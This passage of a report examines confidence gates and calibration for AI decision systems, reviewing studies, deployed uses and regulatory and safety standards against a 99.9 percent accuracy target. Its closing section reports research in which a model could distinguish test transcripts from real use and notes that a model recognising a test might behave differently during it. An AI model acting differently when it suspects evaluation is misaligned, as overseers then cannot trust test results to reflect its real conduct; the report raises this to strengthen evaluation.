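### A test on real records

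Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, used Jev to answer up to 27 questions, such as whether the driver had fallen asleep, about each of 195,857 police descriptions of road crashes in Texas. They compared a sample of Jev's answers with 2,416 judgments by people who couldn't see its answers.

Jev's probabilities ranked the records well but were too high, so adding them up would overstate how often each event occurred. A correction fitted on the human labels reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. The two-decimal scale limits how much such corrections can help. If an event appears in one description in a thousand and the lowest value is 0.01, the uncorrected probabilities must overstate its frequency at least tenfold.

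Rafe and Das also point out that selective error is a poor measure of how well a model detects rare events. If an event appears in one description in 2,000, a model that always answers "no" has an error rate of 0.05 percent at full coverage and meets the 99.9 percent target without finding any cases. They therefore set a target for the records that Jev flags and calculate how many of those a person must read. The refund example uses separate thresholds for "yes" and "no" for the same reason.

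### Forty models on 1,985 emails

In email security, a false alarm is usually the more harmful error, because it removes a legitimate message that the customer never sees. Abnormal, which sells email security, tested 40 models on this problem in October 2026. It generated 1,985 synthetic emails based on difficult attacks and on harmless messages that resemble attacks. The data isn't public, so other researchers can't repeat the test.

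Jev was the best calibrated of the 40 models, and OpenAI's competing Decisions service was also among the best. Large language models that had to state their probabilities ranked in the middle, even when prompted for honest, calibrated numbers. The small open decision models were the worst calibrated.

Abnormal also measured each model's recall, the share of attacks it caught, at 99 percent precision. The models ranked quite differently on recall than on calibration, and the best-calibrated model did not have the highest recall. OpenAI's Decisions service did much better than most of the field, while Jev stood out only for its low price.

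The same underlying OpenAI model, prompted as a language model with little reasoning effort, matched the Decisions service on average over all thresholds but performed much worse at 99 percent precision. Like AUROC in the earlier examples, an average over all thresholds hides differences at high precision, which are the ones that matter here.

Abnormal then trained kev-4b, one of the small open models, on 60,000 examples of email and other classification tasks for about $200. Its recall at 99 percent precision rose from 7 to 66 percent, the highest of any model in the test, and it went from one of the worst calibrated models to one of the best. Its new recall has a 95 percent interval of 50 to 80 percent. The runner-up, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, had a recall of 50 percent, with an interval of 46 to 83 percent, so the test doesn't establish which of the two is better.

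These recall figures are somewhat inflated because Abnormal chose each threshold on the same emails it used to measure the result. When it chose the trained model's threshold on separate emails, precision was 98.6 percent and recall was 67.7 percent. This means 1.4 percent of the alarms were false, fourteen times the 0.1 percent limit.

These percentages come from a small test set, with 637 attack emails and about 950 other messages. The published rates imply that the trained model raised about six false alarms at 99 percent precision and nine at the threshold chosen in advance. At the same recall, 99.9 percent precision would allow less than one false alarm in the whole set. Showing that precision with 95 percent confidence would take roughly 4,600 non-attack messages with no false alarms.

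Abnormal calculated precision as if half of all emails were attacks. If only 1 percent were attacks, about half of such a detector's alarms would be wrong, as the previous section showed.

The training also made kev-4b worse at naming the type of attack. Its score fell from 68 to 37 out of 100 because it began labelling most impersonation and information-gathering emails as scams. Abnormal suspects this happened because the training examples never included attack types. An operator who tested both questions before the training but only the first afterwards would have released the model without noticing the drop.

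### Does the type of model matter?

Abnormal concludes that calibration depends on the model rather than on the interface. A study reviewed by Tang and Zheng supports this. The researchers compared a model built to return typed answers with a matched model trained to write its answer, and they read off the second model's token probabilities. After temperature scaling, both models had an ECE of 0.050.

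*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) goes further and reports that an open model's own output probabilities are better calibrated than Jev's. This may not contradict Abnormal's ranking, because the two tests used different models and questions, and an order on one dataset may not hold on another. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* shows how much the choice of data matters. Pooled over all Choice answers, Jev's ECE was 0.028, compared with 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. Averaged over 33 datasets, the two were nearly equal, at 0.074 and 0.075. Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller open model, was much worse on both measures, with an average confidence of 93.6 percent and an accuracy of 72.8 percent.

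For the largest commercial language models, an operator often has no probabilities to calibrate. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't return token probabilities at all and that commercial services usually withhold them for reasoning models. The operator then has to rely on the confidence the model states, and the paper cites research in which reasoning models often stated more than 85 percent confidence in wrong answers.

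Rafe and Das ran two frontier language models on the crash descriptions and found that only one was calibrated without correction. Similarly, in the chart-reading test described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, while GPT-5.6 Sol was close to calibrated. None of these results is limited to answers with confidence above 0.999.

### Language models that can decline to answer

A language model can also decide whether to answer by having its reasoning checked. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model, the prover, gives an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. A second model, the verifier, accepts the argument, rejects it or challenges its weakest claim, which the prover must then defend. The system counts an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

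A system that used GPT-5.4 as the prover and a smaller version of it as the verifier was tested on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The system accepted 85 answers, two of which were wrong, so it was 97.6 percent accurate on the 43 percent of questions it covered. When GPT-5.4 answered every question directly, it was right 72.7 percent of the time.

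With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover and a small Gemini model as the verifier, accuracy was 97.3 percent at 57 percent coverage. All three errors were in biology, where they made up nearly a quarter of the 13 accepted answers. The system made no errors in about 99 accepted answers in physics and chemistry. Here too, the average hides a weak group, although 13 answers are too few to say how weak it is.

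A simpler method did as well or better in some comparisons. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sedoc and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and accepted an answer only when all eight agreed. This gave 91.5 percent accuracy at 72 percent coverage. The dialogue's best accuracy was 89.9 percent, at 65 percent coverage, but it needed about six calls per question instead of eight. The two methods catch partly different mistakes. On the 107 questions that both accepted, accuracy was 96.3 percent.

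The dialogue also returns a verdict instead of a number, so an operator who needs a strict gate can't simply raise a threshold until the error rate is low enough. Changing the verifier or its instructions can make the system stricter. For example, requiring at least one challenge before acceptance raised Sonnet's accuracy from 84.2 to 89.9 percent. But the operator has to test the system again after each change.

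The method can also fail outright if the verifier knows too little. Sedoc and colleagues repeated the experiment on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. With Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller Claude model, accepted answers were right less often than the others (15.2 percent versus 22.3 percent). Even with the strongest pair, GPT-5.5 checked by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 41 percent of accepted answers were wrong.

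None of these tests could have shown a 99.9 percent rate. Even if a system answered all 198 GPQA questions correctly, its true error rate could still be 1.5 percent.

### Systems in use

AI Engineer reports that Jack & Jill, a recruitment marketplace, already lets Jev decide which candidates to shortlist. Jev scores about 6,000 candidates for each job, and the company passes the top 2,000 to a second model. TypeSafe reported in October 2026 that, in an offline test on 150 jobs, these shortlists included 94.6 percent of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet. The model that Jev replaced kept 93.9 percent, and the difference could be due to chance.

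A shortlist that loses 5.4 percent of the right candidates could still meet the target, because its selective error could be much lower. Suppose managers would like to meet 20 of the 6,000 candidates. The system would then wrongly reject about one of the 4,000 it turns away, an error rate of 0.03 percent. But suitable candidates are so rare that rejecting 4,000 at random would give a rate of only 0.33 percent, so the low figure is weak evidence that the system decides well. The reference standard is also doubtful, since managers probably never saw most of the candidates whom an earlier process had rejected.

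Medical claims can instead make a system look closer to the target than it is. Consider a system that reports normal chest X-rays by itself and passes the rest to a radiologist. Its maker might advertise that it detects 99 percent of abnormal X-rays. Suppose it also recognises 30 percent of normal X-rays as normal, and a hospital sends it 10,000 X-rays, of which 4,000 are abnormal. The system then reports 1,800 normal X-rays and 40 abnormal ones as normal. Its coverage is 18.4 percent, and its selective error is 40 in 1,840, or 2.2 percent.

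To bring the error rate among cleared X-rays below 0.1 percent, the system could clear at most one abnormal X-ray, so it would have to detect more than 99.95 percent of abnormal ones. In a screening programme where 5 percent of X-rays are abnormal, 5 of the 2,855 X-rays the original system cleared would be abnormal, an error rate of 0.18 percent. Readers can therefore compare a detection rate with the 99.9 percent target only if they also know the share of abnormal X-rays and the number cleared.

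The test needs a reliable reference standard as well as enough X-rays. If the standard is a single radiologist's report, an abnormality that both the radiologist and the system miss counts as a correct clearance. A zero-error test would need 2,995 cleared X-rays that show no abnormality on careful review. If the system clears 18.4 percent of X-rays, it would have to read about 16,300 to clear that many.

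### How the results compare with the target

The table lists the results whose published figures allow a count of accepted answers. Some error counts are approximate because the sources give rounded percentages. The upper bounds are one-sided 95 percent bounds, calculated as in the section on thresholds, and assume independent cases. A system would need an upper bound of at most 0.1 percent to meet the 99.9 percent target.

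No result in the table has an error rate as low as 0.1 percent. The Blackjack result is closest, but Blackjack has exact rules and situations that repeat often. Most of the tests used a looser threshold than a strict gate would, so some of these systems might have lower error rates at lower coverage. In the smaller tests, a stricter threshold would leave too few answers to tell whether they do.

| System and task | Rule for accepting | Coverage | Accepted answers | Errors | Selective error | 95% upper bound |
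|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Blackjack moves | Probability of at least 0.9 | 42% | 3,167 | 2–4 | 0.1% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Jev, naming the language of a text | All answers | 100% | 10,000 | about 40 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Jev, reading test in 122 language varieties | Most confident half | 50% | 54,900 | about 700 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Trained kev-4b, emails flagged as attacks | Threshold chosen on separate emails | 28% | about 440 | about 9 | 2.0% (1.4% if half of emails are attacks) | 3.5% |
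| GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4-mini, GPQA Diamond | Verifier accepts, answer unchanged | 43% | 85 | 2 | 2.4% | 7.2% |
| Jev, WMDP-Bio | Probability of at least 0.9 | 67% | 848 | 33 | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| Jev, WMDP-Cyber | Probability of at least 0.9 | 28% | 550 | 41 | 7.5% | 9.6% |
| Jev, SeqQA | Probability of at least 0.9 | about 12% | about 75 | 0 | 0% | about 4% |
| GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | Verifier accepts, answer unchanged | 52% | about 268 | about 110 | 41% | 46% |

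## What do regulators and safety standards require?

The EU's AI Act, US guidance on medical devices and the main functional-safety standards call for an appropriate level of accuracy, a documented judgement about risk or a full report of results. None of them makes calibration a condition of release or sets a general limit of one error per thousand accepted answers. A developer can use a confidence gate to meet such a requirement but must choose and justify the error limit.

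### The EU AI Act

The Act's main safety duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. A system that only sorts support tickets would probably not be high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. An amending law passed this year postponed the deadline for the Annex III uses, which was originally 2 August 2026 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

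*Article 15* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life. The provider must declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The article gives no figure and doesn't mention calibration.

*Article 13* in the same edition also requires the instructions to cover, where relevant, performance for particular groups of people and information that helps the user interpret the output. The requirement to help users interpret the output is probably the best legal argument for calibration, since someone who sees a confidence of 0.999 will tend to read it as a 99.9 percent chance that the answer is correct. But a provider could also meet this requirement by stating that the score isn't a probability.

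Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, comes closest to a confidence gate. Providers must test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and the remaining risk must be acceptable. A selective error of at most 0.1 percent, with a minimum coverage and a level of statistical confidence, would fit that description well. An accuracy of 95 percent on all cases might also fit, if the provider can justify it. One way to justify either threshold is to compare the loss from an error with the loss from a deferral, as Chow's rule does.

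A technical standard could eventually make this more specific. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it has asked the European standards bodies for standards on subjects including accuracy, and a provider that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply with the law. When the Spanish supervisory agency AESIA (2025) published its non-binding guide to accuracy in December 2025, it expected one standard to cover both accuracy and robustness. Accuracy has since become a separate project, which DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page dates to 4 August 2026, sixteen months before the first high-risk duties apply. The abstract on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page describes a document for all sectors, so a single error limit seems unlikely.

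Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that regulators demand proof of safety without providing a way to produce it. They propose statistical tools for calculating an upper bound on a system's true failure rate without access to its internals. They overstate the demand somewhat, because one of the three frameworks they cite, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. Developers can also already calculate an upper bound using the method in the section on thresholds, but the Act doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate to compare it with.

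### NIST on measured accuracy

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, covers the uncertainty of test results, not the confidence a model attaches to its answers. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on all questions of that kind). A gate should be judged on generalized accuracy because the system will meet new cases. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions end up in the test.

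Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, using a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, gives an example in which a group of models averaged about 83 percent on two sets of problems. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. Their answers to the same logic problem varied more. Repeating the table questions would therefore add little evidence about accuracy on new ones.

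The report does not set a passing score. A companion draft, NIST AI 800-2, offers voluntary practices for running benchmarks, as Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes.

### Medical devices and clinical prediction models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Its draft guidance on devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), contains only non-binding recommendations and is labeled "Not for implementation". The guidance therefore can't legally require calibration, but a reviewer might still ask for evidence of calibration if a device's safety depends on it.

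The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a device and the tests that each must pass. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For a device with a confidence gate, the plan could require every retrained version to pass the gate again on new cases.

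TRIPOD+AI (Collins et al., 2024) is a 27-item reporting checklist for papers about clinical prediction models. It lists calibration among the kinds of performance that authors should consider when they explain how they evaluated a model. It doesn't set a required level of performance, so a paper about a badly calibrated model can still meet every item.

### Failures per demand and errors per answer

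Industrial safety standards set numerical targets. IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The more a safety function has to reduce a risk, the higher the level it needs.

| Level | Probability of failure per demand, if needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed more often or continuously |
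|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A demand is a situation in which the safety function has to act, for example when the pressure in a tank gets too high. A relief valve that fails on one demand in a thousand is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. If the pressure gets too high once in ten years, the valve will fail when needed about once in 10,000 years. At the same error rate, the system in the first section makes 400 errors a day.

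The two rates also have different denominators. Suppose a car's camera model gives a million accepted answers about whether the road ahead is clear, and 1,000 of those cases have an obstacle. If the model misses 500 of the obstacles and makes no other errors, its selective error is 0.05 percent, which meets the 99.9 percent target. But it fails on half of all demands, five times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. A model that detects all 1,000 obstacles but also reports 5,000 that don't exist would never fail on demand, yet its selective error of 0.5 percent would miss the target.

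If the model defers an image of a real obstacle and the fallback then misses it, the safety function as a whole has failed, but the selective error doesn't change.

For a fast system, the hourly limits are far stricter than the gate. The system in the earlier example, with ten accepted answers a second, made 36 errors an hour, while SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Such a system could reach SIL 1 only if nearly all of its errors were harmless or were caught in time by another safeguard.

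A low measured error rate also isn't enough to qualify a model for a SIL. The figures in the table apply mainly to random hardware faults. Software faults come from design mistakes, so IEC 61508 recommends development methods for each level to address them. For SIL 2 and above, it advises against using AI to correct faults.

Standards for automated vehicles instead have the developer argue, with evidence, that the product is safe enough. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers autonomous vehicles and similar products. Part of the argument must address uncertainty in learned components. For example, if the software that plans a car's path relies on the camera model's confidence, the developer needs evidence that this confidence is accurate, including in unusual conditions. Neither document sets an acceptable calibration error or a confidence threshold for all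 vehicles.

### Should providers report calibration and coverage?

Argüello Ron and colleagues, whose search-and-rescue robots are covered in the section on deployment, argue that the EU's accuracy rules work only if providers also disclose calibration and coverage. They used 1,240 images of one disaster arena, some rendered by computer and the rest photographed in a physical copy. One model classified terrain in small square patches, 8,058 from simulated test images and 11,413 from real ones, and another labelled objects pixel by pixel.

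| Model and images | Accuracy | ECE | Share of pixels labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain classifier, simulated | 60.4% | 0.385 | not applicable |
| Terrain classifier, real | 58.1% | 0.403 | not applicable |
| Object model, simulated | 54.0% | 0.448 | 6.0% |
| Object model, real | 98.5% | 0.035 | 1.0% |

The object model's accuracy and ECE improved greatly on real images, but both figures cover only the pixels it labelled, and it labelled a sixth as much of the scene as before. An operator looking at the robot's display might not realise that the model had left nearly everything in view unlabelled.

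The evidence on the terrain classifier is weaker. If the patches are independent, the 95 percent interval for the rise in its ECE is 0.005 to 0.032. But patches from the same image resemble each other, and when Argüello Ron and colleagues resampled whole images, the interval was −0.022 to 0.059. Because that interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that real images made this model's calibration worse.

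They also claim that a conventional acceptance test would pass both models, but they don't name a test that would accept a terrain classifier that is wrong 42 percent of the time. A 99.9 percent accuracy requirement would reject both, since even the object model has an error rate of 1.5 percent. Their case for reporting coverage is stronger. If the object model had been right on 99.95 percent of the pixels it labelled, only a minimum coverage requirement would have rejected it.

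Argüello Ron and colleagues' legal argument goes further than the texts they cite. Articles 13 and 15 mention neither calibration nor coverage, and NIST AI 800-3, which they also cite in support, is about the uncertainty of test results. They acknowledge part of this by calling the two articles targets for disclosure, and they do not claim that the robot is legally high-risk.

### Authorising one use at a time

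*The Open-Box Fallacy*, a 2026 position paper, proposes that authorities approve a particular use of a model and keep the power to withdraw that approval. It calls this "calibrated verification", but the term doesn't refer to statistical calibration.

One reason to approve uses separately is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a very similar one. The paper cites a field experiment in which consultants with AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely to solve one complex management problem correctly. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of office work in regulated firms, reports that one open-weights model was 92.7 percent accurate across all the workflows tested but only 31.9 percent accurate at reconciling accounts. It did about as well as chance at saying whether a statement reconciled, and much worse at giving the amount of the discrepancy. The model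 could look passable in a short demonstration with yes-or-no questions, because guessing gets half of them right.

Under the proposal, each use needs six things:

- a defined domain that covers the cases the system really receives
- a way to check its outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named party who is responsible
- a way for affected people to appeal
- triggers, set in advance, for restricting or withdrawing the system

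Each counts as present or absent, and a single absence blocks approval. Even a complete set only allows an authority to consider the use.

A 99.9 percent test result would help mainly with the second item. The others matter because a confidence threshold can stop delivering that accuracy after release, and current monitoring for this is weak. The paper cites a review of 692 FDA-approved AI-enabled medical devices, of which only 62 had documents that included a prospective study for post-release monitoring. A system with a confidence gate could be withdrawn when it triggers the alarm rule described earlier, for example at 15 errors in a random sample of 9,000 accepted answers.

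The proposal's weakness is that it sets no minimum standard for each item. A monitoring plan could count as present whether it would detect a doubling of the error rate within a day or only after years. The proposal therefore still needs numerical requirements like those of the gate.

### Tuning to the test

A single pass mark gives developers a reason to optimise for the test at the expense of real use, and they can do this without obvious cheating. Suppose a head gets 0.02 percent of easy accepted cases wrong and 0.3 percent of hard ones. If real traffic has equal numbers of each, the head's selective error is 0.16 percent, which is above the 0.1 percent limit, so it should fail. If 80 percent of the test cases are easy, the expected error rate is only 0.076 percent, and the head would probably pass a large enough test. A developer can also train on cases that resemble the test, or keep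 testing new versions until one passes by luck.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* recommends that independent evaluators publish their criteria and methods in advance but withhold sensitive tests. If they draw the hidden cases at random from real traffic, the developer can't choose the mix of cases or train on the answers. The developer still learns a little about the test from each reported result, so a new attempt needs new cases.

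The developer should also state the claim before the test. Besides the threshold and the limits discussed earlier, the claim has to specify the model version, the use and the population of cases. A developer who has claimed 99.9 percent accuracy on all incoming tickets at 40 percent coverage then can't report results for only the English tickets, or raise the threshold until almost no answers meet it.

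These measures limit tuning but don't rule it out. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites research in which Gemini 2.5 Pro could often distinguish test transcripts from those of real use (AUROC 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people). A model that recognises a test might behave differently during it, even if the questions are secret. Random checks of accepted answers in real use are harder to game, because there is no separate test to recognise.

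With a limit this strict, a few wrong labels are enough to fail a perfect model, and a developer who can't see the secret test cases can't dispute the labels. The evaluators therefore need a second independent group to recheck them.
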